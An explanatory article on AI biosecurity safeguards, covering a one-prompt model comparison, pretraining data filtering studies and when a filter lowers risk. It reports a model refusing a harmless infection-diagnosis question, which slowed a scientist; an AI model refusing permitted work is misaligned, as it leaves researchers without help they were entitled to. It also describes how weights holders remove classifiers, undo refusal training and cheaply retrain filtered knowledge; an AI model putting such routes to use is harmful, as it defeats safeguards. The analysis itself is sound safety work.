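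The question was about clinical metagenomics, in which laboratories sequence all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is causing an infection. Human DNA gets in the way, so some laboratories use saponin, a soap-like compound, to break open the human cells first. Quick asked the models to research how this works. These are the best scores for each model:

| Model | Open-weight? | Score | Cost of the answer |
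|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 85% | $0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 75% | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 75% | $2.15 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Yes | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Refused | $0.02 |

The comparison used a single prompt, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. The ranking could easily change with another question. DeepSeek's score also fell to 60% when it spent less effort on reasoning. Because the prompt was a harmless question about diagnosing infections, the comparison shows that Anthropic's filter slowed a scientist down, but not that an attacker would get equally good help from an open-weight model.

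However, an attacker would probably get some kind of answer. In SecureBio's BioTIER tests, even the strictest open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous prompts. Refusals are also less durable in open-weight models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has a model's parameters can simply remove a separate classifier, and can often undo refusal training with few resources.

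How good an open-weight model's answer would be depends on how far such models trail the best closed ones. Maiwald and colleagues put the delay at a few months. They warn that without better safeguards, open-weight models may keep spreading the dual-use abilities of frontier models within months of their release. Frontier models can still improve a lot in that time. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable roughly matched Opus 5 in June 2026 and had more than twice its score by November. An open-weight model that matches Opus 5 on a literature question may be far behind Fable 5.2 on difficult research.

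On that one prompt, the open-weight models did about as well as Opus 5, the model that answers most of the biology questions Fable's filter redirects. If this holds more widely, the filter leaves an attacker with roughly the help that is available elsewhere and withholds the additional help Fable could give beyond Opus 5.

### Removing knowledge before training

A published guard model or a filter around an open-weight model protects only those who choose to run it. The main alternative is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the open-model research group EleutherAI, contrasts this with refusal training and input filters, which only suppress what a model already knows.

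*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) reports an early test at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about CBRN weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering reduced the models' advantage over random guessing by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and an ordinary model scores 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

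*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper that the EleutherAI post accompanied, found a larger effect. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on data with and without material about biological threats. According to lead author Kyle O'Brien, the filtered models scored close to chance on tests of that knowledge, with no notable loss of general knowledge.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied during a conversation, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore less effective when the facts are already on the web. A model that has never learned about a pathogen might still read a paper on it and help a user understand the paper.

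Further training can also restore the missing knowledge. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, this took up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, far more than it usually takes to undo refusal training. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text, since a long medical article may contain only one worrying paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they found that removing tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, and did less damage to other abilities.

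### The protein study

Specialised biology models need this kind of protection more than chatbots do, because few have any other safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other notable biological models. Many of the biological models are protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids the way a chatbot learns from sentences. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

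Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full collection of proteins and others on versions without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins.

The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and for some families the filtered models performed almost as well as the unfiltered ones.

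The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored nearly all the lost ability. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) summarises filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". The cost of restoring the ability rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Restoring an ability would also be harder if the necessary data, unlike most protein sequences, were not public.

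The study measured how well models predict proteins, not how much they would help an attacker, and the researchers trained each version only once. Filtering the data may also leave harmful knowledge inside a model, as Scale AI and its partners found in their work on models such as Evo 2, which learns from DNA.

General progress in models' abilities can also outweigh the effect of filtering. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from the training data of a new model that is much better at programming than the last one. The new model may be worse at hacking than it would have been without filtering, but still far better at it than the previous model.

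Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers have strong reasons to improve. But the protein models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well. Data filtering should therefore work best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that the model can't work out from the rest of its training data.

### Which data is dangerous?

Developers who filter training data have to decide what to remove, but Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". Some developers have voluntarily excluded viral data based on their own best guess.

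Pannu and colleagues have proposed rules for biological data similar to those for sensitive health records, and more than 100 researchers have endorsed them. Most data would stay open. The rules would restrict only a narrow set, such as datasets that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, and legitimate researchers could still get access. Restricting the data would also address the main weakness in the protein study, because nobody can retrain a model on data they can't obtain. But it would work mainly for new data, since nobody can take back what is already on the web.

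In the protein study, removing only some virus families from the training data barely changed the models' performance on the others. A list that leaves out a dangerous family would therefore leave the model's ability to work with that family in place, while a list that is too broad would deprive vaccine researchers of a useful tool. Developers may be able to ease this conflict by training a model so that its dual-use knowledge sits in a small set of parameters, which they delete from the public version and keep in a version for trusted users.

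### When one company's filter lowers the risk

A filter on one company's model lowers total risk only to the extent that the blocked answer is better than the attacker's next-best source. In the earlier example with invented figures, answering a research question did $1,000 of expected harm and a fallback cost the researcher $20. The $1,000 assumed that the resulting attack would not otherwise have happened. If an open-weight model would have helped some of the attackers just as much, the figure falls:

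| Share of attackers who could do as well elsewhere | Expected harm that a fallback prevents | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | Fall back |
| 90% | $100 | Fall back |
| 98% | $20 | Equal |
| 99% | $10 | Answer |

On these figures, the availability objection holds only if nearly every attacker has an equally good alternative. That is plausible for textbook biology and questions like the one about saponin, but much less so for hard analytical work on a model well ahead of its open-weight rivals. A provider could use the same test to decide when to loosen a filter on an older model, because the filter prevents less harm as open-weight models catch up.

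Comparing a new model with one already available can mislead if every developer does it separately. Beam's developers measured their model against Kimi K3, and the next company may measure its own against Beam. Each release could then appear to add almost nothing, although ten releases together might add a great deal.

A filter's value also depends on what blocked users do next. The platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case had a competitor's model as a backup, so at least some users switch. But the case was discovered only because the platform's users tried Claude first. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer from the start gets help that is a few months out of date and leaves no conversation for anyone to investigate.
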